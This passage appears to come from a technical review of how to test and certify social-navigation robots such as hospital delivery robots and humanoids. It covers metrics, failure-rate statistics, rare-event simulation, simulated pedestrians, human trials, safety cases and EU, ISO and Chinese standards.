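Baselines also need the same information as the new policy. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a new policy with a standard MPPI planner on a real robot. The policy received each person's velocity, but the planner treated people as occupied squares on a map. The planner often held its course until someone was close, so the missing velocities probably explain part of its poor result.

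The stopping rule matters because a tester who keeps going will eventually get good-looking results. A robot that fails in 3% of runs will produce 100 runs in a row without a failure after about 670 runs on average. If the designer changes the software after a failure, the count has to start again, preferably on scenarios that played no part in the change.

### What to measure

A collision rate doesn't show how severe the collisions were. Two robots with different planners may each hit someone in 2% of runs, one at 0.1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. If the robots have equal mass, the faster impact has 225 times the kinetic energy. Many tests can't show this difference because they end the run at the first contact. The simulator should at least record the impact speed, the body part hit and whether the person was trapped, so the designer can compare each contact with the force limits.

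Near misses are more common than collisions, so the designer can estimate their rate from fewer runs. In trials with real robots, Wang and colleagues counted any approach within 0.3 metres of a person as a failure. A near-miss rate is useful for comparing similar policies, but a robot that often passes close to people at walking pace may injure fewer of them than one that does so rarely but at high speed.

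The other metrics are needed because a robot can look safe by achieving little. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-based navigation models in photorealistic simulated buildings. In the hardest episodes, a model called NoMaD hit no people, but it failed by hitting obstacles in 96% of episodes and probably seldom got far enough to meet anyone. Average trip times can also mislead. Another model, NavDP, averaged 121 seconds in medium episodes and only 56 seconds in hard ones, because the average covers only successful trips and just 3% of the hard ones succeeded.

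Researchers often measure intrusion by the time a robot spends in zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described: intimate (under 0.45 metres), personal (0.45 to 1.2 metres), social (1.2 to 3.6 metres) and public (over 3.6 metres). In the familiar crowd that Li and colleagues simulated, a robot using the geometric rule ORCA intruded on people for the smallest share of time, 1.5%, yet it collided in 31% of episodes. Keeping far from people can also stop a robot from finishing its trip. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight planners on a real robot. At a narrow turn, the planner that kept furthest from people finished only one run in five. It stopped in the corner just as a walker appeared, and participants gave it the lowest overall rating.

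A robot can also save its own time by wasting other people's. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, measured this by simulating each scene with and without the robot and comparing how long each pedestrian took. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) uses a similar pair of runs to measure how far the robot pushes people off their paths. Tan and colleagues compared three controllers over 2,496 runs each:

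| Outcome | Avoids late | Pulls aside early | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Hit something else | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay, worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The first controller completes the most trips. ORCA delays people least but often hits walls and other objects. The controller designed to be the most considerate hits pedestrians most often. A paper that reported only one of these rows could make either the first controller or ORCA look best.

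### Comparing whole curves

Suppose planner A hits someone in 1% of runs and takes 24 seconds per trip, while planner B hits someone in 2% and takes 18 seconds. B may be a worse planner, or it may just be set to be less cautious. The tester can find out by running each planner at several levels of caution, for example by varying the tail fraction or the collision limit, and plotting collision rate against trip time. If B takes 20 seconds when it is cautious enough to hit someone in only 1% of runs, it is the better planner at that level of safety.

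Plotting a policy's performance against the difficulty of the task is also useful. Zhang and colleagues tested their dense-crowd policy with and without its reward for respecting personal space. Among 15 people, the policy reached the goal without a collision in 94.8% of runs with the reward and 95.6% without it. Among 21 people, the figures were 86.4% and 79.6%. If the designers had tested only at the lower density, they would have had no reason to keep the reward.

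### What a number of runs can prove

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time. With no failures:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
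| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% |

The first row applies to much of the real-robot benchmark by Trepella and colleagues, who ran each planner five times in each scenario. They acknowledge that this limits statistical power. Their most reliable planner succeeded in all 40 of its runs, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of 7%.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and match the conditions of use. A hundred runs in one corridor with slightly different starting positions provide much less evidence than a hundred varied encounters with people. Learned policies add another source of variation, because training the same network again gives a different policy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on how many neighbours their policy takes as input, its success rate among 17 people averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across five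 training runs. Testing one trained network thousands of times would not reveal that spread.

Detecting a small difference between planners takes many runs. In the corridor simulation from the section on collision limits, the first planner succeeded in 98% of runs and the second in 96%. With 100 runs each, those rates would mean two failures and four. If the planners were equally good and had six failures between them, a gap of at least two would occur 68% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of the second planner to 7 in favour of the first. The tester would need about 1,140 runs per planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 98% and 96%.

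Running both planners on the same scenarios makes them easier to compare, because the tester can ignore every scenario in which both succeed or both fail. If two equally good planners differ in six scenarios, the chance that the same planner succeeds in all six is about 3%.

For the earlier tolerance of one injury per million hours, the same formula requires about 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to accumulate them. Even if the robots' true injury rate were a third of the tolerated rate, the fleet would have only a 37% chance of completing those hours without an injury.

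Simulation shortens testing, but it is hard to know whether the simulated people would cause accidents as often as real ones. At 30 meetings an hour, 3 million hours contain 90 million meetings. Wang and colleagues' simulator runs about 1,000 steps per second on one graphics card, and each step covers a tenth of a second. At that speed, 90 million ten-second meetings would take about 104 days on one card, or roughly a day on 100 cards.

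### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then corrects the results for that change. Suppose one walker in 10,000 suddenly turns back into the robot's path, and the robot hits 20% of those who do. The true collision rate is then 1 in 50,000 meetings, so ordinary sampling would take 50,000 runs on average to produce one collision.

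The tester can instead make half of the simulated walkers turn back. Each of those runs gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated one, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 500 of 1,000 walkers turn back and the robot hits 100 of them, the estimate is:

(100 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00002

This matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million runs for the same precision.

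The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If walkers actually turn back once in 1,000 meetings, the estimate is ten times too low. The method can also miss a failure that the tester didn't think of. Suppose someone also steps out from behind a trolley in one meeting in 10,000, and the robot hits half of them. This raises the true rate to 7 in 100,000, but the 500 runs without a turning walker have only a 2.5% chance of including such a collision. The tester would usually report 2 in 100,000 with a small error margin. If such a collision did occur in the runs, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate a hundredfold.

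*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) addresses this problem by sampling several kinds of failure at once. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the sampling to the current situation in each run. On four test systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling.

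Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely way for the robot to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

Here s is the state of the simulation and a is a disturbance, such as a walker's change of direction or a sensor error. Reinforcement learning can do the search, with rewards for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. The second reward is necessary because in many systems a search can almost always reach some failure, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) explains. For example, a walker who sprints at the robot from behind will hit it whatever the planner does, so the designer learns little from that failure.

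For example, a walker might collide with the robot after looking away for three steps in a row. If the probability of looking away is 10% at each step, this path has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sprint with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would also cause a collision, but the search should report the first path because it is more likely. The designer can then fix how the planner responds to distracted walkers.

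The search returns a single path to a collision, not a failure rate. If that path has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 other paths to a collision each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the others are together ten times as likely as the reported one. A search that finds no collision is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the paths that lead to one.

These methods now work on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a newer method, diffusion-based failure sampling, to a self-driving truck system. Both found failures where ordinary sampling had found none. The newer method needed more computing but found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. Robots on wards pose a different problem from trucks on roads, but rare failures are hard to find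 in both.

### Simulated people

The choice of simulated pedestrian can change a result more than the choice of planner. The simplest option is to replay recorded walkers, as *SocNavBench* (2021) does. Their speeds and turns are real, but they ignore the robot. They may walk into a stationary robot that a real person would step around, which makes the robot look worse than it is. Replay also hides the disturbance a robot causes, because recorded people cannot react to it. *SocNavBench* defends replay for places such as hospitals, where a robot carrying laundry should give way to people anyway, but accepts that trials with real people are still needed.

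Even human operators have trouble avoiding simulated pedestrians who follow fixed paths. In tests by Huang and colleagues, people who steered the robot by its camera hit someone in 2.5% of easy episodes and 18.5% of hard ones. Errors in the recordings also matter. Wang and colleagues reconstructed their scenes from walking-tour videos and found that the camera holder's own path broke the simulator's collision rules in 28% of episodes, although that person had presumably walked the route without hitting anyone.

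A social-force model pushes simulated pedestrians away from the robot, so the crowd tends to make way and the test can miss that the robot barges through. Learned models such as Trajectron++ can reproduce subtler behaviour, but they may smooth out rare movements, and their errors can build up over a long simulation.

Wang and colleagues trained three policies, each with a different kind of walker, and tested every policy with all three kinds, over 2,155 episodes per test. Each figure is the share of episodes in which the robot hit a pedestrian.

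| Policy trained with | Tested with replayed walkers | Tested with social-force walkers | Tested with learned walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed walkers | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Social-force walkers | 21.1% | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Learned walkers | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.2% |

All three policies hit far fewer people when the walkers moved out of the robot's way. The policy trained with social-force walkers probably learned to rely on this, and a test with the same walkers would have missed almost two-thirds of its collisions. The learned walkers gave nearly the same results as replay, but both were based on videos of people reacting to a person with a camera, so neither shows how people react to a robot.

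People also differ in ways that none of these models captures by default. *HuNavSim* (2023) includes simulated people who approach the robot out of curiosity or try to block it, and they produced completely different metrics from ordinary walkers. When Tan and colleagues changed only how hurried their walkers were, 9% of comparisons between controllers reversed on the robot's travel time and 22% reversed on the average delay to pedestrians. The team created the walkers by asking a language model how 600 fictional people would respond to a robot, so the figures show that rankings can change but not how often they would in a real hospital.

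A designer can test the policy with several kinds of simulated pedestrians and judge it by its worst result. At least one test should include people who never react to the robot.

### Current benchmarks

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) calls for a common simulator, or at least a common interface between simulators, but researchers still use many simulators. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) lists these simulators' metrics, including collision and success rates in Arena-Bench, and path quality and disruption of pedestrians in *SocNavBench*.

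A recent version of Arena has photorealistic streets and pedestrians that follow a social-force model. Wang and colleagues tested policies in 160 of its scenarios. Their replay-trained policy succeeded in 81.2% of them, and HEIGHT, the best earlier policy, succeeded in 75.0%. Two equally good policies would show a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The policy trained with social-force pedestrians succeeded in only 58.1%, even though Arena's pedestrians follow the same type of model. Evidently, two simulators can produce quite different crowds with the same type of model.

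In the 500 episodes of the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, the robot receives only camera images, depth readings and the position of its goal. None of the four models succeeded in more than 22% of the easy episodes, while human operators succeeded in 95.5%. Most of this gap is not due to the presence of people, since the models succeeded in only 23% to 41% of episodes in a separate test with everyone removed. A designer who wants to know how a policy treats people should also run this second test, to separate social failures from difficulty getting around furniture.

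### From simulation to a real robot

Some recent studies have tested the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. Wang and colleagues ran theirs on a four-legged robot in 20 scripted trials per method. The replay-trained policy succeeded in 19, the policy trained with learned walkers in 15, and the MPPI planner in 8. The first two ranked in the same order as in Arena, which is encouraging, but two policies would do so by chance half the time, and the difference between 19 and 15 is also within the range of chance. The replay-trained policy failed once because the real robot, which could move at only 0.5 m/s, was too slow to get out of an approaching person's way. The simulator had not included this speed limit.

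Huang and colleagues trained NavDP further on data from their simulator and then tested it on a real robot. NavDP's success rate doubled, from 10% to 20% with one pedestrian and from 5% to 10% with two. With 20 trials per setting, that is three extra successes in 40 trials, too few to show that the simulator helped.

Real people's behavior accounts for part of the gap between simulation and reality. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot moved more slowly through real crowds than simulated ones, although it could exceed 3 m/s in open space. The simulated people followed simple motion rules, while real participants stopped, turned, sped up or deliberately got in the way. Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position also contributed. *Ratatouille* (2025) describes the same mismatch in the other direction, for a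 policy trained on real data and tested in simulation, but argues that simulation is still a practical way to compare 11 models under identical conditions.

Trepella and colleagues had planned to include reinforcement learning in their real-world benchmark, but most of the policies they considered performed poorly outside simulation. One popular model could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. They therefore tested only conventional planners. The 320 runs produced 278 successes, seven collisions with people, eight collisions with the surroundings, 24 timeouts and three software failures.

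A more direct check would be to record real encounters between the robot and people, rebuild them in the simulator, and compare how closely the robot passes, how hard it brakes and how long people wait. Agreement on these common events would support the simulator's estimates of ordinary performance, but it would be weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts one injury per million hours from the behaviour it includes, but leaves out something patients do that causes another ten. The real rate would be 11 per million hours, and more simulated runs would not reveal the difference.

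## Testing with people and approving the robot for use

The designer has to test the real robot, first with instruments and then with people, because simulation can't show how hard the robot hits or whether a patient finds it frightening. The designer then has to show the results to whoever approves the robot for use.

### From dummies to patients

Each stage of physical testing should expose people only to hazards that an earlier stage has brought under control. For the hospital delivery robot, the order might be:

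| Stage | What the designer learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and dummies | Contact force and pressure, stopping distance | Every reading is within its limit |
| Trained staff | Whether the robot detects live people, and how it fails | Staff can stop it safely in every planned fault |
| Recruited participants | Comfort, misunderstandings, how people walk around it | No unexplained contact or near miss |
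| Supervised use on a ward | Behaviour among beds, visitors and shift changes | Near misses and calls for help stay below agreed rates |

In the contact tests, engineers drive the robot into a force sensor mounted behind a spring and a soft pad. They choose the spring and pad to imitate one part of the body. They use dummies to test detection and braking, since a dummy on a moving platform can cross the robot's path a hundred times at the same speed. But a dummy won't grab the robot for support, and it can't show whether a light push would make an unsteady person fall.

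Trained staff test the robot next because they know how it may fail and where its emergency stop is. That knowledge also makes their behavior a poor predictor of how visitors will act, since visitors may stand in places where no engineer would.

A software change can require repeating an earlier stage of testing. If the designer changes the tail fraction from 10% to 5% and keeps the same speed limit, the contact measurements are still valid, but the trials with participants need repeating because people may respond differently to a robot that waits more often.

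The whole sequence can take years. Generative Bionics, an Italian maker of humanoid robots, plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027 and expects a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

### What an ethics committee allows

Before researchers recruit participants, an ethics committee normally reviews the trial. It checks that the risk is low and justified by what the researchers are likely to learn. Participants must understand what they are agreeing to and be free to leave. Consent is harder to obtain in a hospital, because a patient with dementia may be unable to give it and a visitor may wander into the test corridor without having agreed to take part. Researchers can close the corridor or have a supervisor walk behind the robot, but either precaution makes the trial less like ordinary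 use.

Ethical review also limits what a trial can show about injury. No committee should approve a comparison in which researchers expect the less cautious robot to hurt someone. Both robots must therefore already be safe enough to test, often at low speed and with a supervisor holding the emergency stop. As a result, the trial will almost certainly not reveal any difference in serious injury.

Suppose 40 participants each meet the robot 20 times. At the earlier tolerance of about 3 injuries per 100 million encounters, their 800 encounters would produce about 0.00003 injuries on average. The same trial could still detect a fairly small difference in comfort between two robots. If everyone rates both robots on a seven-point scale, and the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about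 0.7 points.

Comfort ratings are imperfect because participants may rate the robot generously to be polite, and most are meeting it for the first time. Researchers can also measure how far people step aside, how often they hesitate and whether they look back. These results matter for approval too, because the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress that working near a machine can cause.

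### How people respond to caution

Lasota and Shah's 2015 study of human-aware motion planning compared two versions of a robot arm. One took the shortest path, and the other predicted where the person would reach next and moved around that area. Twenty participants worked with each version, placing screws on a table while the arm worked over the same area. With the second version, the arm kept 15.1% further from people, the work took 5.57% less time, and participants reported feeling safer and more comfortable.

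In this case caution saved time, because the arm changed its route early instead of stopping. The study is good evidence for that kind of caution in a repetitive task, where a person's next movement is easy to predict. It is weaker evidence for the same caution in a corridor, where the robot may have no other route.

Stopping can make people less comfortable, which may be why participants in the benchmark by Trepella and colleagues gave their lowest rating to the planner that kept furthest away. The planners differed in many ways besides caution, so the cause is uncertain, but someone would understandably dislike a robot that keeps its distance by blocking the way.

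The same risk setting can also produce good or bad behaviour depending on the forecasting model. In the few real-robot runs by Nishimura and colleagues, the more risk-averse setting worked well only when the forecasts accounted for the robot's plan. A designer who sees a robot hesitating should therefore check its forecasts before making it less cautious.

A cautious robot could also make people careless. Adam Millard-Ball argued in a 2018 analysis of self-driving cars that pedestrians will cross more freely if they know the cars will always yield. If a more cautious policy halved the chance of contact each time someone stepped in front of the robot, but people did so three times as often, contacts would rise by 50%.

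Direct evidence of this effect near indoor robots is thin, though people can trust a robot too much. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, 26 participants followed a guide robot to a room, where the researchers staged a fire alarm. All 26 then followed the robot's directions, although half had just watched it guide them badly. The experiment didn't compare levels of caution, and people may behave differently when a robot is in their way than when it offers directions. A trial that looks for carelessness has to last long enough for people to get used to the robot. Researchers should compare how closely participants cut in front of it on the first day and after several weeks.

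### Building a safety case

A safety case connects these results to a decision. It is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain's defence safety standard asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" supported by evidence. For the hospital robot, the main claim might be that it will injure fewer than one person per million hours on two named wards. The designer then divides this into smaller claims:

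| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A contact at the speed limit will not injure anyone | Force and pressure tests | Nobody is frail or trapped against a wall |
| The robot stops before reaching anyone it detects | Braking tests with a full cart on a wet floor | The brakes stay as good as they were in the tests |
| The robot detects everyone nearby | Ward trials with separate ceiling cameras | Nobody is lying on the floor or hidden by a trolley |
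| Contacts occur in fewer than one encounter in 30,000 | Simulation and supervised use | Patients behave like the people in the data |

The risk measure affects only the last row of the table. A low conditional value at risk is evidence about the outcomes that the planner predicts, and the designer still has to show that those predictions match what happens on the ward. The table may also omit some assumptions, such as that nobody tampers with the software. Most of the 121 humanoid studies that Sárosi reviewed focused on physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

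A safety case makes it easier to find a weak step in the argument, because a nurse who doesn't know what a chance constraint is can still point out that patients on the ward often sit on the floor. However, a team that sets out to prove its robot safe may collect only favourable evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. A hospital could ask a separate team to look for flaws in the robot's safety case, and pay that team whether or not the robot is approved.

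### A learned planner and a simple monitor

Many designers keep a learned planner outside the safety function, the part of the system that carries the formal guarantee. The planner proposes commands, and a separate, simpler controller checks a few quantities, such as the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest object, and brakes if they break a fixed rule. Lui Sha described the general idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Generative Bionics says its humanoid has independent safety-critical control alongside its AI, and its chief executive contrasts being clever on average with being safe in the worst case. These are the company's statements about its design, not test results.

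The best argument for the split is that engineers can verify the monitor. They can examine every branch of a short program, which they can't do for a neural network with millions of weights. They can also retrain the planner without certifying the monitor again, provided the new planner doesn't break an assumption behind the monitor's certification.

Separating the planner from the monitor also makes the target easier to test. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once every million hours. Confirming that rate directly would take about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, but testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the planner and 3,000 deliberately dangerous commands for the monitor.

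This calculation holds only if the planner and monitor fail independently. If 1% of the planner's dangerous commands come from a fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting the danger, such as dirt on a shared scanner, about 11 dangerous commands get through per million hours instead of one. Using separate sensors reduces this problem, though fog or a glass door may still interfere with both.

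Another objection to the split is that the monitor protects only against what it measures. A distance rule won't stop a robot from blocking a fire exit or handing a patient the wrong tray. A simple rule may also make the robot brake so often that staff look for ways to disable the monitor. Cutting a humanoid's power can make it fall, so its monitor has to include enough balance control to reach a safe position. That makes the monitor more complex, which weakens the main argument for having one.

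The case for the split between planner and monitor is strong for a wheeled robot that can stop safely. The planner's risk measure still matters because it determines how often the robot gets close enough to people to need the monitor, and how it treats them when the monitor doesn't intervene. The split is also useful for a humanoid, but the designer needs additional evidence about the software that keeps the robot upright.

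### European law at the end of 2026

Machinery, including robots, placed on the European Union market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive from that date, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Manufacturers will have to show that a machine meets the essential health and safety requirements, draw up a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

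Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, machinery will have its own AI requirements instead of following those of the AI Act directly. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, attributes this approach to the special nature of machinery and a wish for simpler rules. The European Commission has to write the requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The January 2027 date still stands, according to an explanatory note from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

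The new requirements will cover AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, including those that act as safety components. Under the European Union's amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software intended solely for automation or better performance doesn't have a safety function. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to rely on a conventional monitor for the safety guarantee and describe the learned planner as automation.

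This distinction is hard to apply to a risk-averse planner, because reducing harm is part of the planner's purpose. If two companies sold nearly the same planner, and one advertised its risk measure as protection for patients while the other called it a navigation feature, the first would be more likely to face the stricter rules. The second could still face them, since the AI Act's original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people.

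### International and Chinese standards

The main standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. The final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still awaiting formal approval in June 2026, almost a year after ISO registered it. The draft covers personal and commercial robots and considers the conditions for physical contact with people. It excludes medical and industrial uses. A robot that only carries laundry through a hospital is probably a commercial service robot, but one that lifts patients may not be.

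The standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is at an earlier stage and was a committee draft in June 2026. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so even the finished standard won't cover a humanoid in a public hospital corridor. A second part will deal with how companies integrate such robots into a workplace. According to the original ISO proposal, a new standard is needed because the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

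ISO's working draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. That assumption suits a hospital better than limits based on tests of healthy adults.

China is moving quickly, but its rules for humanoids are also unfinished. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan from August for at least 100 standards by 2028. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), an industry ministry notice dated 2 December, proposed writing or revising nine mandatory national standards and invited public comment from 3 to 9 December. The proposals include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design for humanoids, according to Xinhua. The ethics standard would require a user to confirm before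 the robot makes intimate physical contact, and would give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter. The ministry is still asking whether to start the projects, so manufacturers don't yet have to comply with the proposed requirements.

None of these rules is known to prescribe a risk measure. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the severity and probability of a possible injury, but gives no formula for combining them over a distribution of outcomes. The published summaries of the ISO drafts and the Chinese proposals mention no such formula either. A designer may therefore use CVaR, a chance constraint or neither. This freedom is reasonable because the best measure depends on the task, but it leaves assessors with no standard way to compare a robot limited to "5% risk" with a competing robot whose 5% limit refers to something else.

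### Injuries and near misses

In the clearest recent case, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that a humanoid demonstrating martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang in 2026 kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach. The boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. Local media identified the robot as a Unitree G1, and the boy reportedly escaped serious injury. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the kick as accidental. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers maintained the robot was functioning "as intended".

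The robot may well have been carrying out a fixed routine. If so, it wasn't weighing the risk to a child who walked into it, and no choice of risk measure would have helped. The show depended on spectators staying out of reach, and a barrier would have kept them there.

Lim gives the force of a G1 kick as about 100 newtons. ISO's limit for a brief impact to an adult's abdomen is 220 newtons, yet the boy crouched in pain. Either Lim's figure is too low for a spinning kick or the adult limit is a poor guide for small children. Lim also describes a dancing G1 that injured a child with its arm at a festival in Shanxi in March, and a robot that left its track at a competition and hit a spectator.

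Evidence from inside companies is harder to get. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI sued the company. The engineer alleged that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed the engineer for poor performance.

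These cases show some of the ways robots can hurt people, but we can't calculate an injury rate from them. Nobody has published how many hours such robots spend near the public, and news outlets are far more likely to report an accident filmed in front of a crowd than a bruise in a warehouse.

### Monitoring after release

A single hospital can't measure the rate of rare injuries by waiting for them. If each of its 20 robots works 5,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 100,000 hours a year. At the tolerated rate of one injury per million hours, the hospital would expect one injury in ten years. If the true rate were ten times higher, the hospital would still have a 37% chance of seeing no injuries in the first year.

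Pooling reports from many owners makes such a difference easy to see. Robotics & Automation News cites a projection by Counterpoint Research that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If 50,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, there would be 100 injuries a year at the tolerated rate and 1,000 at ten times that rate. Pooling works only if owners report injuries, manufacturers report working hours, and investigators can tell which robot and software version was involved. The EU's planned reporting requirements and China's proposed identity codes could help meet some of these conditions.

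Warning signs that occur often can reveal a problem much sooner. Suppose the 20 robots have 4,800 meetings with people a day, and their safety filters step in during 2% of them, or 96 times. If a software update raises this to 3%, the daily count rises to 144, far too large a jump to be chance if the meetings are independent. The hospital can then restore the old version before anyone is hurt. It can track hard braking, emergency stops and missed predictions in the same way.

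These counts can drop even when the robot has not become safer. A robot with a dirty scanner detects fewer people, so its filter intervenes less often and its log looks better. The log will also omit a patient who fell a minute after the robot brushed against them without detecting the contact. To find such cases, the hospital has to compare the robot's records with independent sources, such as ceiling cameras, staff reports and the ward's record of falls.
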